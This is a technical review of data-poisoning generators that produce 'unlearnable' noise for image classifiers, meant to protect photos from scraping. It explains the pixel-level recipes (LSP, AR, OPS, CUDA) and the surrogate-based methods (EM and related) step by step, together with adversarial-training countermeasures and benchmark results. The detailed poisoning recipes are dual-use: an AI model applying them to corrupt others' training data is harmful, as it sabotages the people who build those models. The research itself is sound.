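# Model-free and model-based data-poisoning attacks: pixel-level and surrogate-model generators of unlearnable noise

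## What unlearnable noise is and how its generators are divided

Unlearnable noise is a change to every image in a training set, too small for a person to notice. It is designed so that an image classifier trained on the altered images fits them well but fails on images without the noise. The technique is a form of data poisoning, the deliberate alteration of training data to damage the resulting model. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gave it its current name and its protective purpose, which is to make personal photographs useless to companies that scrape the web for training data.

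Unlearnable noise can greatly reduce a network's test accuracy. CIFAR-10 is a standard benchmark with 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Huang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common image-classification network, on the clean images, and it labelled 94.77% of the test images correctly. After training on the same images with their noise added, it labelled only 19.93% correctly. Random noise has a much smaller effect. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) added random noise under the same size limit, and the network still reached 90.52%.

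### The data owner and the trainer

The data owner holds the clean images and adds the noise once, before release. The owner cannot change the images or interfere with training afterward. Fowl and colleagues also assume that the owner does not know the trainer's network architecture, starting parameters or training routine. The trainer collects the altered images with their correct labels and trains a new model from scratch. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) assumes that the trainer has neither the clean originals nor the noise.

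That last assumption is relevant to the form of the noise. Sample-wise noise differs from image to image, while class-wise noise is one pattern shared by all images of a class. Class-wise noise takes less computation to make, but Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, point out that a trainer who obtains one clean original can work out the pattern and subtract it from every image that carries it.

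Most experiments alter the whole training set. This is realistic for a social media company that processes every upload before publishing it, the case Fowl and colleagues have in mind, but much less so for a single user. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) treats partial protection as more likely in practice, and the effect is much weaker when some images are left clean. When Liu and colleagues put noise from eight different generators on 90% of CIFAR-10, the resulting networks could still learn from the 5,000 clean images and reached 70% to 82% accuracy.

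Papers use conflicting names for the two parties, which can mislead readers. Fowl and colleagues call the data owner the poisoner or attacker and the trainer the victim. Huang and colleagues call the data owner the defender, and Liu and colleagues call the trainer the attacker. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, call the data owner the "protector" and the trainer the "adversary". *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026) uses "attacks" for the trainer's countermeasures. The term "availability attack" keeps the older usage, in which the data owner is the attacker. It refers to the noise itself, which makes the data unavailable for learning. Fang, Li and colleagues follow that usage in *Re-thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, so they use "defences" for the trainer's countermeasures.

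### The objective and why nobody solves it directly

Write $x_i$ for a training image, $y_i$ for its label, $\delta_i$ for the noise, $f_\theta$ for a classifier with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ for the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's predictions get worse. The data owner would like to solve

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(f_{\theta^*(\delta)}(x),\,y)\big] \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i).$$

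In the right-hand part, the trainer finds the parameters that best fit the noisy images. In the left-hand part, the owner chooses the noise so that those parameters give the highest possible loss on clean images from the same source, $\mathcal{D}$.

This is intractable for deep networks. For each update to the noise, the owner must work out how a slight change in it would alter the trained model, which requires running the whole training procedure and differentiating back through it. Early poisoning work relied on simple models such as support vector machines, for which the inner problem can be solved exactly. A later shortcut replaced the full training run with a few training steps, but it proved ineffective against deep networks.

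Researchers who generate unlearnable noise therefore solve an easier problem and hope that its solution also works for the original one. Huang and colleagues replace the outer maximisation of the loss on clean images with a minimisation of the training loss on noisy images, so that little is left for the model to learn. Fowl and colleagues instead drop the inner problem and compute the noise against one fixed model trained on clean data. Yu and colleagues make their synthetic noise without any optimisation. In each case, the only way to find out whether the noise meets the original objective is to train a model on the noisy images and test it on clean ones.

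### Noise budgets

A noise budget keeps the change hard to see. The usual one is

$$\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon = 8/255,$$

which lets each colour value, on its scale from 0 to 255, move by at most 8. Some generators limit the total length of the noise instead, typically to $\|\delta_i\|_2\le 1$ with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so noise that used the full 8/255 everywhere would have a length of about 1.74. The length limit is thus tighter overall, but it permits bigger changes at individual pixels.

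Some generators have no budget. CUDA, which filters each image with a random filter chosen for its class, changes CIFAR-10 images by about 21.87/255 per pixel on average. When Liu and colleagues clipped those changes to 8/255, the accuracy of a network trained on the images with ordinary flips and crops rose from 24.74% to 87.45%, compared with 91.45% for clean data. Most of CUDA's effect in that test therefore depended on exceeding the budget that other generators keep to. If a comparison ignores budgets, a method can easily look better only because it changes the images more.

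### Standard and adversarial training

Let $x_i'=x_i+\delta_i$ be the noisy image. In standard training, the trainer takes the data as given and chooses the parameters $\theta$ for which the loss $\ell(f_\theta(x_i'),y_i)$, averaged over all $n$ images, is lowest.

Adversarial training first worsens each image. In the formulation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, applied here to noisy images, the trainer solves

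$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|a_i\|_\infty\le\rho}\;\ell(f_\theta(x_i'+a_i),\,y_i).$$

The trainer looks for the change $a_i$, no larger than the adversarial radius $\rho$, that most raises the model's loss, and then updates the model on the changed image. The search usually takes several small steps along the sign of the loss gradient, clipping the change to the allowed radius after each step. The trainer repeats the search as the model changes, whereas the owner's noise stays fixed after release. At $\rho=0$ the formula reduces to standard training.

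Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, give a reason to expect this to work against unlearnable noise. The clean image lies within the noise budget of the noisy one. If the adversarial radius is at least as large as the budget, the clean image is among the candidates in the trainer's search, and the worst loss found there cannot be lower than the loss on the clean image:

$$\max_{\|a_i\|_\infty\le\rho}\ell(f_\theta(x_i'+a_i),y_i)\;\ge\;\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)\quad\text{when }\rho\ge\epsilon.$$

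A model that does well on the worsened images must then also do well on the clean ones. This inequality holds however the owner made the noise, but it depends on the radius. Fang and colleagues usually set the radius to 4/255 against a noise budget of 8/255, where the guarantee does not apply. In their tests on clean CIFAR-10 images, adversarial training at 4/255 itself lowered accuracy from 94.66% to 89.51%, so 89.51% is the ceiling for results at that radius.

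Tao and colleagues also explain the mechanism in terms of features, the patterns in an image from which a model predicts its label. A feature is robust if it keeps its meaning when the pixels change slightly, and non-robust otherwise. On their account, adversarial training resists the noise because it stops the model from relying too heavily on non-robust features. Fang and colleagues therefore class it as a feature-based defence, a way of training intended to make the model use the content of the image rather than small added signals.

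### What counts as success

Clean test accuracy, the model's accuracy on unaltered test images, is the common measure, but researchers disagree about what score is best. Huang and colleagues want the model to match random guessing, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. Fowl and colleagues want the accuracy as low as possible and reached 6.25%.

A score below chance is odd if the aim is to stop learning, because a model that is so consistently wrong must have learned something about the classes and attached the wrong labels to it. Fowl and colleagues showed this by relabelling their noisy images with the classes that the noise imitated. Models trained on the relabelled images did almost as well as models trained on clean data. Liu and colleagues therefore prefer the random-guessing standard, and extend it to partly protected data. If 30% of the images are clean, the model should do as well as one trained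 on that 30% alone. The choice of standard matters little for adversarial training, where accuracies tend to stay well above chance and lower is better by either standard.

### Three families of generator

Fang and colleagues first divide generators by whether the data owner trains a surrogate model, a stand-in for the trainer's unknown model. Model-free generators add noise to the pixels by a set procedure, while model-based generators use a surrogate to shape the noise. They then divide model-based generators by whether the owner trained the surrogate in the standard way (non-robust) or adversarially (robust).

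| Family | Generator | Where the noise comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | LSP (linearly separable perturbations) | random coloured patches, similar within a class |
| Model-free | AR (autoregressive perturbations) | a rule that computes pixel values from neighbouring ones |
| Model-free | CUDA (convolution-based unlearnable datasets) | a random filter for each class |
| Model-free | OPS (one-pixel shortcut) | a single altered pixel |
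| Non-robust model-based | EM (error-minimising noise) | a surrogate whose training loss the noise lowers |
| Non-robust model-based | TAP (targeted adversarial poisoning) | a fixed surrogate that the noise pushes towards a wrong class |
| Non-robust model-based | NTGA (neural tangent generalisation attacks) | a mathematical approximation of how wide networks train |
| Robust model-based | REM (robust error-minimising noise) | error-minimising noise computed on adversarially worsened images |
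| Robust model-based | EntF (entangled features) | the features of a network pre-trained adversarially |

EM comes from Huang and colleagues, TAP from Fowl and colleagues, and LSP from Yu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues abbreviate LSP as SP.

Other writers make the same first division but use different names. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, call the two groups surrogate-free and surrogate-based methods, as do Liu and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues also group LSP, AR, OPS and CUDA together, but call them "structured shortcuts", a name based on the kind of signal rather than how it is made. Classifying by signal can give a different result from classifying by how the signal is made. For example, Zhang and colleagues count UMed, a method for medical images, among the structured shortcuts, although Li, Chen and colleagues list it as using a surrogate.

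The line between robust and non-robust surrogates is less clear. Fang and colleagues place REM in the robust family when they review earlier work, but a page later they argue that its surrogate is non-robust and that REM is essentially a variant of EM.

### The claimed trade-off

In *Towards Generalizable Data Protection With Transferable Unlearnable Examples*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2023) credited LSP and CUDA with "remarkable efficiency" because both generators work directly on pixels. They argued that this is also a weakness. Pixel-level generators need no information about the features of the clean data, so their noise has no significant relation to those features, which leaves it open to feature-based defences such as adversarial training. They called this "a fundamental limitation that cannot be easily mitigated". Their later paper extends the argument to AR and OPS and still attributes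 the weakness to an "inherent design principle", but omits the praise for efficiency and the remark about mitigation.

This claim is stronger than saying that pixel-level noise fails under adversarial training, because it also attributes the failure to the design itself. Yet Fang and colleagues hold that EM, TAP and NTGA fail under adversarial training too, and their 2023 paper groups all three with LSP and CUDA as "non-robust". If noise from a standard surrogate does no better, ignoring the data's features cannot be the whole explanation. The premise that the noise ignores these features is also doubtful for CUDA. Its filters are random, but they act on the image itself, so the resulting change depends on the image's content.

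Neither paper's main comparison under adversarial training can confirm or refute the claim, because both test EM, TAP, NTGA and REM and leave out every pixel-level generator. The two surveys suggest the opposite of the claim. Li and colleagues mark CUDA and OPS as robust and EM as not robust, and Zhang and colleagues credit CUDA, but not EM, with resistance to changes in the training pipeline. However, these are labels in summary tables rather than measurements under shared conditions, and CUDA's larger changes to the image may partly explain its favorable ratings. The claim is still a hypothesis, and a fair test must train models on both kinds of noise with comparable budgets and the same adversarial radius.

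## How pixel-level generators make noise

LSP, AR, OPS and CUDA each give the images of a class a shared signal that images of other classes lack. A network trained on the altered images can predict the label from that signal alone. It then fails on clean images, which lack the signal. The methods differ in how much the data owner must know about the images. This difference matters because Fang and colleagues assume that pixel-level generators need no information about the features of the clean data.

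### LSP: random patches

Yu and colleagues had found that a linear classifier could tell the classes apart using only the noise from several model-based generators. They built LSP to test whether noise with that one property, made without a network, would do as much damage. LSP draws a short list of random numbers for each image, keeps the lists similar within a class, and spreads each number over a square patch of pixels. For a 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 image and 8-by-8-pixel patches, it works as follows.

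1. Set the grid to $\lfloor 32/8\rfloor+1=5$ patches on each side. A pattern then has 25 patches and needs 25 coordinates.
2. For each of the 5,000 images in class $k$, draw a random point $g_i$ with 25 coordinates from the standard normal distribution.
3. Multiply the points by a random 25-by-25 matrix $A_k$, drawn afresh for each class, so that the points of each class scatter in their own way.
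4. Pick a vertex (corner) of a 25-dimensional hypercube that no other class has taken, and add its coordinates $c_k$ to every point of the class.
5. Copy each coordinate 64 times to fill an 8-by-8 patch. The 25 patches form a square of 40 by 40 pixels, from which the owner crops a piece of 32 by 32.
6. Scale the result to the allowed length and add it to an image of class $k$.

Before the patches come in, the noise for image $i$ is thus the point

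$$z_i = g_iA_k + c_k .$$

The random part $g_iA_k$ differs from image to image, which makes the noise sample-wise. All images in a class share the vertex $c_k$. If the sides of the hypercube are long enough compared with the scatter, a flat surface separates any two classes. A hypercube in 25 dimensions has more than 33 million vertices, enough for every class to have its own.

Yu and colleagues limit the length of the noise to $\sqrt{d}\,\epsilon'$, where $d$ is the number of values in the image and $\epsilon'=6/255$. For a CIFAR-10 image, the limit is $\sqrt{3072}\times 6/255\approx 1.30$. Noise that changes every value by exactly 6/255 has this length, but some patches can change by more if others change by less.

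ResNet-18 reached 13.54% clean test accuracy after training on CIFAR-10 with this noise, compared with 94.69% without it. Other networks scored between 10.6% (DenseNet-121) and 28.3% (VGG-11). Noise made the same way lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 96.2% to 8.0% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), from 79.7% to 11.0% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet (larger photographs), and from 74.8% to 9.0% on CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes). Random guessing would score 1% on the last two datasets, so the network still learned a little about the images.

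Yu and colleagues also tested the noise in a case closer to its intended use, altering the training photographs of only 50 of the 10,575 people in a face dataset. The trained network recognised those 50 people in 13.6% of their clean test photographs and everyone else in more than 80% of theirs.

The patches are essential. In a control experiment, Yu and colleagues skipped the grid and drew one coordinate for every value in the image. The classes still clustered around separate vertices, but test accuracy on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 stayed high when the trainer used ordinary random crops and flips, so linear separability alone is not enough. They suggest that patches help by making neighbouring pixels alike, as they tend to be in photographs. This plausibly helps the noise withstand random crops, which shift the image by a few pixels. Most of an 8-by-8 patch still overlaps its old position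 after a small shift, whereas noise that changes at every pixel no longer lines up with itself.

### AR: a rule linking neighbouring pixels

Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, put the class signal in the relation between neighbouring pixels. An autoregressive process is a sequence in which each new value is a weighted sum of earlier ones. AR applies such a process inside a window of 3 by 3 pixels. Eight values in the window are already known, and they determine the ninth, in the bottom right corner:

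$$x_t=\beta_1x_{t-1}+\beta_2x_{t-2}+\dots+\beta_8x_{t-8}.$$

Here $x_{t-8},\dots,x_t$ are the nine values in reading order, and the weights $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_8$ are specific to the class. A general autoregressive process adds new randomness at every step, but this one omits that term.

To make the noise for one image, the owner fills the first two rows and columns of a grid with random numbers. The window then moves left to right and top to bottom, computing one new value at each position. The owner repeats this for the red, green and blue layers, each with its own eight weights. For CIFAR-10, the grid is 36 by 36, and the owner cuts off the first four rows and columns, which contain the random start. The owner then scales the noise to a length of 1, equivalent to changing every value by about 4.6/255, and adds it to the image. AR noise is therefore smaller than LSP noise, which has a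 length limit of 1.30. Each image gets a new random start, so two images of the same class carry different noise that obeys the same rule.

The reason to expect a network to pick up this rule is that a single small filter can detect it. Take the eight weights in reversed order, put $-1$ in the ninth place, and slide this filter over the noise. At every position the result is

$$\beta_8x_{t-8}+\dots+\beta_1x_{t-1}-x_t=0,$$

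because the sum of the first eight terms is $x_t$ by construction. Noise from another class does not obey this rule and gives other values. Convolutional networks consist largely of small filters that slide over the image in this way, so the rule suits what they compute.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues demonstrated the point with a three-layer network whose parameters they set by hand. The first layer holds the ten filters, one for each class, and replaces negative responses with 0. The second keeps each filter's largest response, and the third subtracts that response from 1. The filter that matches the noise responds with 0, so its class gets the highest score. Without any training, the network correctly classified 5,000 noise patterns from each of ten rules.

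That test used the noise alone, but in training the noise is added to a picture. The matching filter cancels the noise but still responds to the picture. The owner can reduce that response by choosing weights that add up to 1, as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues do. The whole filter then adds up to 0, so it barely responds to the picture in evenly coloured areas such as sky. In those areas the matching filter's output stays near zero, while the filters of other classes still respond to the noise.

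The owner finds the weights by trial and error, without using any images. A search program draws eight random numbers and scales them to add up to 1. It then generates noise from three random starts and discards the weights if the values grow without limit. It also discards them if a filter from an earlier class responds too weakly to the new noise, because the two rules would be hard to tell apart. The search continues until every class has a rule.

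The same rules can be reused on other datasets. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues applied one group of ten sets of rules to three datasets with ten classes each. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 93.62% to 11.75% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.40% to 6.77% on SVHN. On STL-10, it fell from 83.65% to 11.65%, with the noise length set to 3 to suit the larger images of 96 by 96 pixels. This is strong evidence that AR needs only the labels and the image size. The noise worked less well on a vision transformer, a network that does not rely on sliding filters, but still limited its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 19.66%.

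AR's rule can be compared with two cruder kinds of noise. One gives every image of a class the same 16 blocks of random colour, and the other gives every image of a class the same random value at each pixel. At length 1, both worked about as well on ResNet-18 as the published generators, with accuracy of 15.75% for the blocks and 18.45% for the random pixels. At length 0.5, accuracy rose to 47.35% with the blocks and 93.76% with the random pixels, but was only 14.28% with AR. The random pixels also failed at length 1 on VGG-19, which reached 81.98%. A pattern shared by all images of a class can therefore be enough under favourable conditions, but AR's rule works at a smaller length and depends less on the network.

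AR is less effective under the more common limit of 8/255 per value, where accuracy rose to 20.49%. This is probably because the researchers met the limit by shrinking the whole pattern until its largest value fitted. A few values in AR noise are much larger than the rest, so the shrinking left most values far below the limit. Reducing only the largest values would have broken the rule that links each value to its neighbours.

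### OPS: one pixel per class

*One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) replaces a single pixel in each image, using the same position and colour for all images of a class. It finds this position and colour by searching the training images, unlike LSP and AR, which use random patches and random rules.

The search considers eight colours, which result from setting red, green and blue each to either zero or full strength. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 positions, so there are $1{,}024\times 8=8{,}192$ candidates for each class. For position $p$ and colour $\xi$, the change to an image $x$ is

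$$D(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{3}\big|x_j(p)-\xi_j\big| ,$$

where $j$ runs over red, green and blue. The search computes $D$ for every image of the class and picks the candidate with the highest score

$$\frac{\text{mean of } D}{\text{variance of } D}.$$

A high mean indicates that the new colour differs strongly from what the images usually have at that position, and a low variance indicates that it differs by a similar amount in all of them. Suppose one candidate changes the pixel by 2.4 on average with a variance of 0.05, and another by 2.7 with a variance of 0.20. Their scores (mean divided by variance) are 48 and 13.5, so the search selects the first candidate, whose change is smaller but more consistent.

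OPS does not limit how far the pixel may change. Turning a black pixel white is a change of length $\sqrt{3}\approx 1.73$, more than LSP or AR allows for the whole image. But the change affects less than a thousandth of the pixels, and a viewer who does not know where to look can easily miss it. OPS is therefore hard to measure on the same scale as noise that covers the whole image.

Changing one pixel in each training image cut ResNet-18's clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.01% to 15.56%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with images of 224 by 224 pixels, accuracy fell from 76.18% to 9.68%. Wu and colleagues also trained versions of another network with 0.37 million to about 146 million parameters. Their clean test accuracy stayed between 14.74% and 21.75%, with no steady trend as size increased.

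When Wu and colleagues chose each class's pixel position and colour at random, accuracy averaged 50.67% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 11.29 points. Pixels found by the search lowered accuracy by about 35 points more. The search also worked with only 1% of the training set, or about 50 images per class. The pixels it found reduced accuracy to 32.87% when applied to the whole set.

Wu and colleagues also tested position and colour separately. Accuracy was 46.22% when each class had a fixed position but random colours, and 85.34% when each class had a fixed colour but varying positions. Position therefore contributes more, but the full effect needs both. Altering more pixels strengthens the effect. With three altered pixels per image, accuracy fell to 9.74%, about the level of guessing.

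### CUDA: a blur filter per class

*CUDA* (Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi, 2023) blurs the images of each class with a different filter. A blur filter is a small grid of weights that slides over the image and replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it. For CIFAR-10, the owner makes a 3-by-3 filter for each class as follows.

1. Choose one of the nine cells at random and set its weight to 1.
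2. Draw the other eight weights at random between 0 and the blur parameter, 0.3. A secret seed for the random number generator allows only the owner to reproduce them.
3. Slide the filter over every image of the class.
4. Divide the result by its largest value, so that all colour values lie between 0 and 1 again.

If $s_y$ is the filter for class $y$ and $*$ stands for the sliding operation, called convolution, the published image is

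$$\tilde{x}=\frac{x*s_y}{\max(x*s_y)} .$$

The eight small weights average 0.15 each and sum to about 1.2, so the surrounding pixels together contribute slightly more to the result than the pixel with weight 1. If the weight of 1 falls outside the centre cell, the filter also shifts the image by one pixel. For the larger ImageNet images, Sadasivan and colleagues use 9-by-9 filters with a blur parameter of 0.06.

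CUDA blurs the image rather than adding a separate pattern to it. The change is the difference between the blurred and original images, so it is small in even areas and large along edges. Sadasivan and colleagues chose this approach because they believed that adversarial training defeats small added noise, and they wanted to make larger changes to images without destroying their content.

ResNet-18 reached 18.48% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after training on CUDA images, compared with 94.66% after training on the originals. On ImageNet-100, its accuracy fell from 80.66% to 8.96%. Starting from a pre-trained network helped only partly. When Sadasivan and colleagues continued training such a network on CUDA images, it reached 42.42%, compared with 94.19% when they used clean images for training.

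A control using one filter for the whole dataset shows that the networks learned to recognise the filters. With that filter, made with the same settings, accuracy was still 90.47%. If blur did its damage by destroying image content, the single filter should have lowered accuracy about as much as the class-specific filters did. The harm must therefore come almost entirely from the differences between the classes' filters.

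In the other control, Sadasivan and colleagues blurred the test images as well. When each test image received the filter of its own class, the networks' accuracy was 99.91%. When each received the filter of the next class, accuracy fell to 2.53%, well below the 10% expected from guessing. The images kept their content in both cases, so the networks were evidently classifying them by filter.

The structure of a convolutional network makes this easy. *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (2026), which analyses CUDA, splits a network into its first filter and all the layers after it. Two successive convolutions act like one convolution with a combined filter, apart from small differences at the border. Blurring a class's images therefore has nearly the same effect as giving that class its own version of the first filter, apart from a change in brightness.

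#### The theory behind CUDA

Sadasivan and colleagues support the recipe with a simplified model of two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each data point is $x=y\mu+z$, where $\mu$ is a fixed vector and $z$ is standard normal noise, so the classes are round clouds of equal size centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The best possible classifier checks which side of the flat boundary $\mu^\top x=0$ a point is on. It is right with probability $\Phi(\|\mu\|_2)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If $\mu$ has length 2, this probability is 97.7%.

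The model's version of CUDA applies a one-dimensional filter with weights $(a_y,1,a_y)$ to class $y$. Filtering is the same as multiplying by a matrix $A_y$ that has 1 on its diagonal and $a_y$ directly beside it. Class $y$ then has its centre at $yA_y\mu$ and covariance matrix $A_y^2$. The filter therefore changes the shape of the cloud as well as its position. The best boundary between the two filtered clouds is

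$$x^\top\big(A_{-1}^{-2}-A_{1}^{-2}\big)x+2\mu^\top\big(A_{-1}^{-1}+A_{1}^{-1}\big)x+c=0,$$

where the constant $c$ depends on the two filters. The first term makes the boundary curved and uses the difference in shape to tell the classes apart. If both classes have the same filter, the first term and $c$ vanish and the boundary is flat again, though it may be tilted. This matches the experiment in which one filter for all classes did little harm.

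The main theorem shows that, for any nonzero $\mu$ and any filter for one class, some filter for the other class makes the classifier for filtered data less accurate on clean data than the original classifier. The original flat boundary is the best possible for clean data, so a classifier with any other boundary must do worse. The theorem sets no minimum for the drop in accuracy, so a fraction of a percentage point would satisfy it.

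Sadasivan and colleagues also give an upper bound on the accuracy to show how large the drop can be, but the bound as printed cannot be correct. It approaches zero as the two filters become more alike, even though the classifier would then still be right more than half the time. The simulations are better evidence because they include a calculation from the two boundaries that does not use the bound. With 1,000 data points in 100 dimensions, clean accuracy tended to fall as the filter weights grew. This agrees with the network experiments, where stronger blur generally gave stronger protection.

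#### How much of the effect comes from the size of the change

CUDA lost most of its effect when Liu and colleagues clipped its changes to 8/255 and trained with random crops and flips. The clipped images gave more protection without crops and flips. In that setting, clipping raised accuracy from 10.35% to 65.47%, compared with 83.93% for clean images. Some of the signal therefore survives clipping, but ordinary crops and flips remove most of its remaining effect.

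Clipping is a harsh way to impose a budget on CUDA because it cuts off the largest changes, which lie along the edges, and the clipped picture is no longer the result of one filter applied evenly. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues avoided clipping AR noise for a similar reason. An owner who wanted to stay within 8/255 could instead choose weaker filters, but testing the clipped version does not show how well they would work.

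### How well the results hold up

The original papers used different training schedules and noise sizes, so small differences between their results mean little. Two later papers tested several generators together. *The Devil's Advocate* (2023), which is mainly about removing such noise with image-generating models, reports results for LSP and AR under the same conditions. Liu and colleagues also tested CUDA. All figures in the table are percent accuracies on clean test data for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after standard training.

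| Training images | Original paper | *The Devil's Advocate* | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.62 to 94.69 | 94.50 | 91.45 |
| LSP | 13.54 | 10.82 | 23.92 |
| AR | 11.75 | 12.09 | 17.57 |
| OPS | 15.56 | not tested | not tested |
| CUDA | 18.48 | not tested | 24.74 |

Liu and colleagues' LSP result is ten points higher than the original, perhaps partly because they limited the noise to a length of 1 instead of 1.30. Their training schedule probably contributed too, since their AR result is also higher even though the noise length was the same. Even so, no entry for altered images exceeds 25%.

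Li and colleagues suggest that noise made without a surrogate model may sometimes be weaker than noise made with one. Results under standard training show little sign of this. In *The Devil's Advocate*, the four model-based generators EM, TAP, NTGA and REM gave accuracies between 7.86% and 24.85%, and LSP and AR fell within that range. In Liu and colleagues' tests, AR did better than all four.

### What the recipes need to know

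The recipes can now be compared with the premise of Fang and colleagues. The table lists what determines the noise in each case.

| Generator | Label | Content of the image itself | Other images of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSP | yes | no | no |
| AR | yes | no | no |
| OPS | yes | only the pixel that the new colour replaces | yes, to find the position and colour |
| CUDA | yes | yes, because the filter acts on it | no |

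A data owner could make LSP or AR noise before seeing a single image, as long as they knew the image size, the number of classes and the number of images in each class.

OPS uses information about the clean data, if pixel values count as such information. Its search depends on those values, and choosing a pixel by search rather than at random makes a difference of 35 points. CUDA is an intermediate case because its filters are random but act on the image itself.

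Fang and colleagues could reply that by "features" they mean only the patterns a trained network uses to recognise objects, which none of the four recipes uses. But a generator that neither trains nor queries a network has no access to those patterns, so on this reading the premise only restates the definition of "model-free". It applies equally to all four generators and cannot explain any difference between them under adversarial training.

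## How surrogate models trained in the ordinary way make noise

Unlike the makers of pixel-level noise, a data owner with a surrogate model can find out which pixel patterns a network uses to tell the classes apart. The owner does this by computing the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the image. This gradient has one number for each colour value, giving the direction and rate at which the loss changes when that value rises slightly. The owner then uses the gradient to adjust the image while keeping the network's parameters fixed, whereas normal training adjusts the parameters and leaves the images unchanged.

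### The common loop

EM, TAP, NTGA and a later method called SEP (self-ensemble protection) all use versions of one loop:

1. Train a surrogate.
2. Compute the gradient of its loss with respect to every colour value.
3. Move each value up or down by a small fixed step $\alpha$, according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Clip any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original image.
5. Repeat from step 2, or from step 1 if the surrogate should change too.

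Steps 2 to 4 make up one step of projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^{(t)}\mp\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x^{(t)}),y)\big)\Big).$$

The minus sign lowers the loss, the plus sign raises it, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the clipping. The trainer's search in adversarial training works the same way but always uses the plus sign.

The step uses only the gradient's sign, so a colour value with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient. This suits a budget of 8/255 per value, which lets the owner change every value by the full amount.

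### One step by hand

Take an image with only three colour values, $x=(0.5,\,0.6,\,0.4)$, and a linear surrogate with weights $w=(2,\,-1,\,0.5)$. The surrogate computes the score $s=w\cdot x$ and answers "cat" ($y=+1$) if it is positive and "dog" ($y=-1$) if it is negative. The image shows a cat, and the score is $1.0-0.6+0.2=0.6$, so the answer is right. With the logistic loss $\ell=\log(1+e^{-ys})$, the loss is 0.437 and the gradient is

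$$\nabla_x\ell=-\frac{y}{1+e^{ys}}\,w=-0.354\times(2,\,-1,\,0.5)=(-0.71,\;0.35,\;-0.18).$$

The signs are $(-,+,-)$. To lower the loss, the owner moves against them and changes the image by $\alpha\times(+1,-1,+1)$, which has the same signs as the weights. A linear surrogate gives the same signs at every step, so with $\alpha=0.8/255$ the noise reaches the budget after ten steps:

$$\delta=\tfrac{8}{255}\times(+1,\,-1,\,+1).$$

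The score rises by $\tfrac{8}{255}\times(2+1+0.5)=0.11$, and the loss falls to 0.400. To raise the loss, the owner reverses every sign. The score then falls to 0.49, and the loss rises to 0.478.

These shifts are small because the image has only three values. With 3,072 values and weights of the same typical size, the score would shift by about 112, because every change pushes it in the same direction. If the signs of the changes were random, most would cancel out and the shift would typically be about 2. This helps explain why random noise under the same limit does so little harm.

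In this example, every cat gets the same noise and every dog gets the opposite noise. Liu and colleagues build their own generator, PIL, on linear surrogates. In a deep network, the gradient also depends on the image, so each image gets its own noise.

### EM: lowering the loss

Huang and colleagues solve

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i).$$

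This is the formula for adversarial training with the inner maximum replaced by a minimum. The surrogate and the noise both work to lower the same loss, and the owner updates them in turn. For CIFAR-10 with separate noise for each image, the procedure is:

```
start with an untrained surrogate and initial noise
repeat
    take 10 training steps on the noisy images
    for every image:
        take 20 PGD steps that lower the loss (step size 0.8/255)
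    measure the surrogate's error rate on the noisy images
until the error rate is below 1%
```

For class-wise noise, the owner keeps one pattern per class and updates it with a single step for each image of that class, and the loop stops at an error rate of 10%. Class-wise noise made from only a fifth of the training images lowered ResNet-18's accuracy to 16.42%, compared with 19.93% for sample-wise noise.

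Huang and colleagues reason that an image with almost no loss leaves the model nothing to learn. In the hand example, the gradient for the weights contains the same factor, $1/(1+e^{ys})$, as the gradient for the pixels. This factor is 0.354 at a score of 0.6 but only 0.007 at a score of 5, so an image that the model already classifies confidently barely changes the weights.

This explanation is incomplete because the low loss is the surrogate's. The trainer starts with a new network, which has a high loss on the same images until it learns to predict the labels from the noise. The content of the images stops mattering only after that. Huang and colleagues also describe their aim as a strong correlation between noise and labels, which fits this sequence better than "nothing to learn" does.

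They also warn that the surrogate must not train for too long between updates of the noise. The linear example suggests why. Suppose the weights came from long training on clean images, and a new classifier learned only the loss-lowering noise. Its weights would point in the direction $(+1,-1,+1)$, and it would give the clean cat a score of $0.5-0.6+0.4=0.3$, which is still correct, so it would have learned something true about cats from the noise. In EM, after the first few batches, the surrogate trains only on images that already carry optimised noise, so it can reach a low loss by using the noise, whatever the clean images look like.

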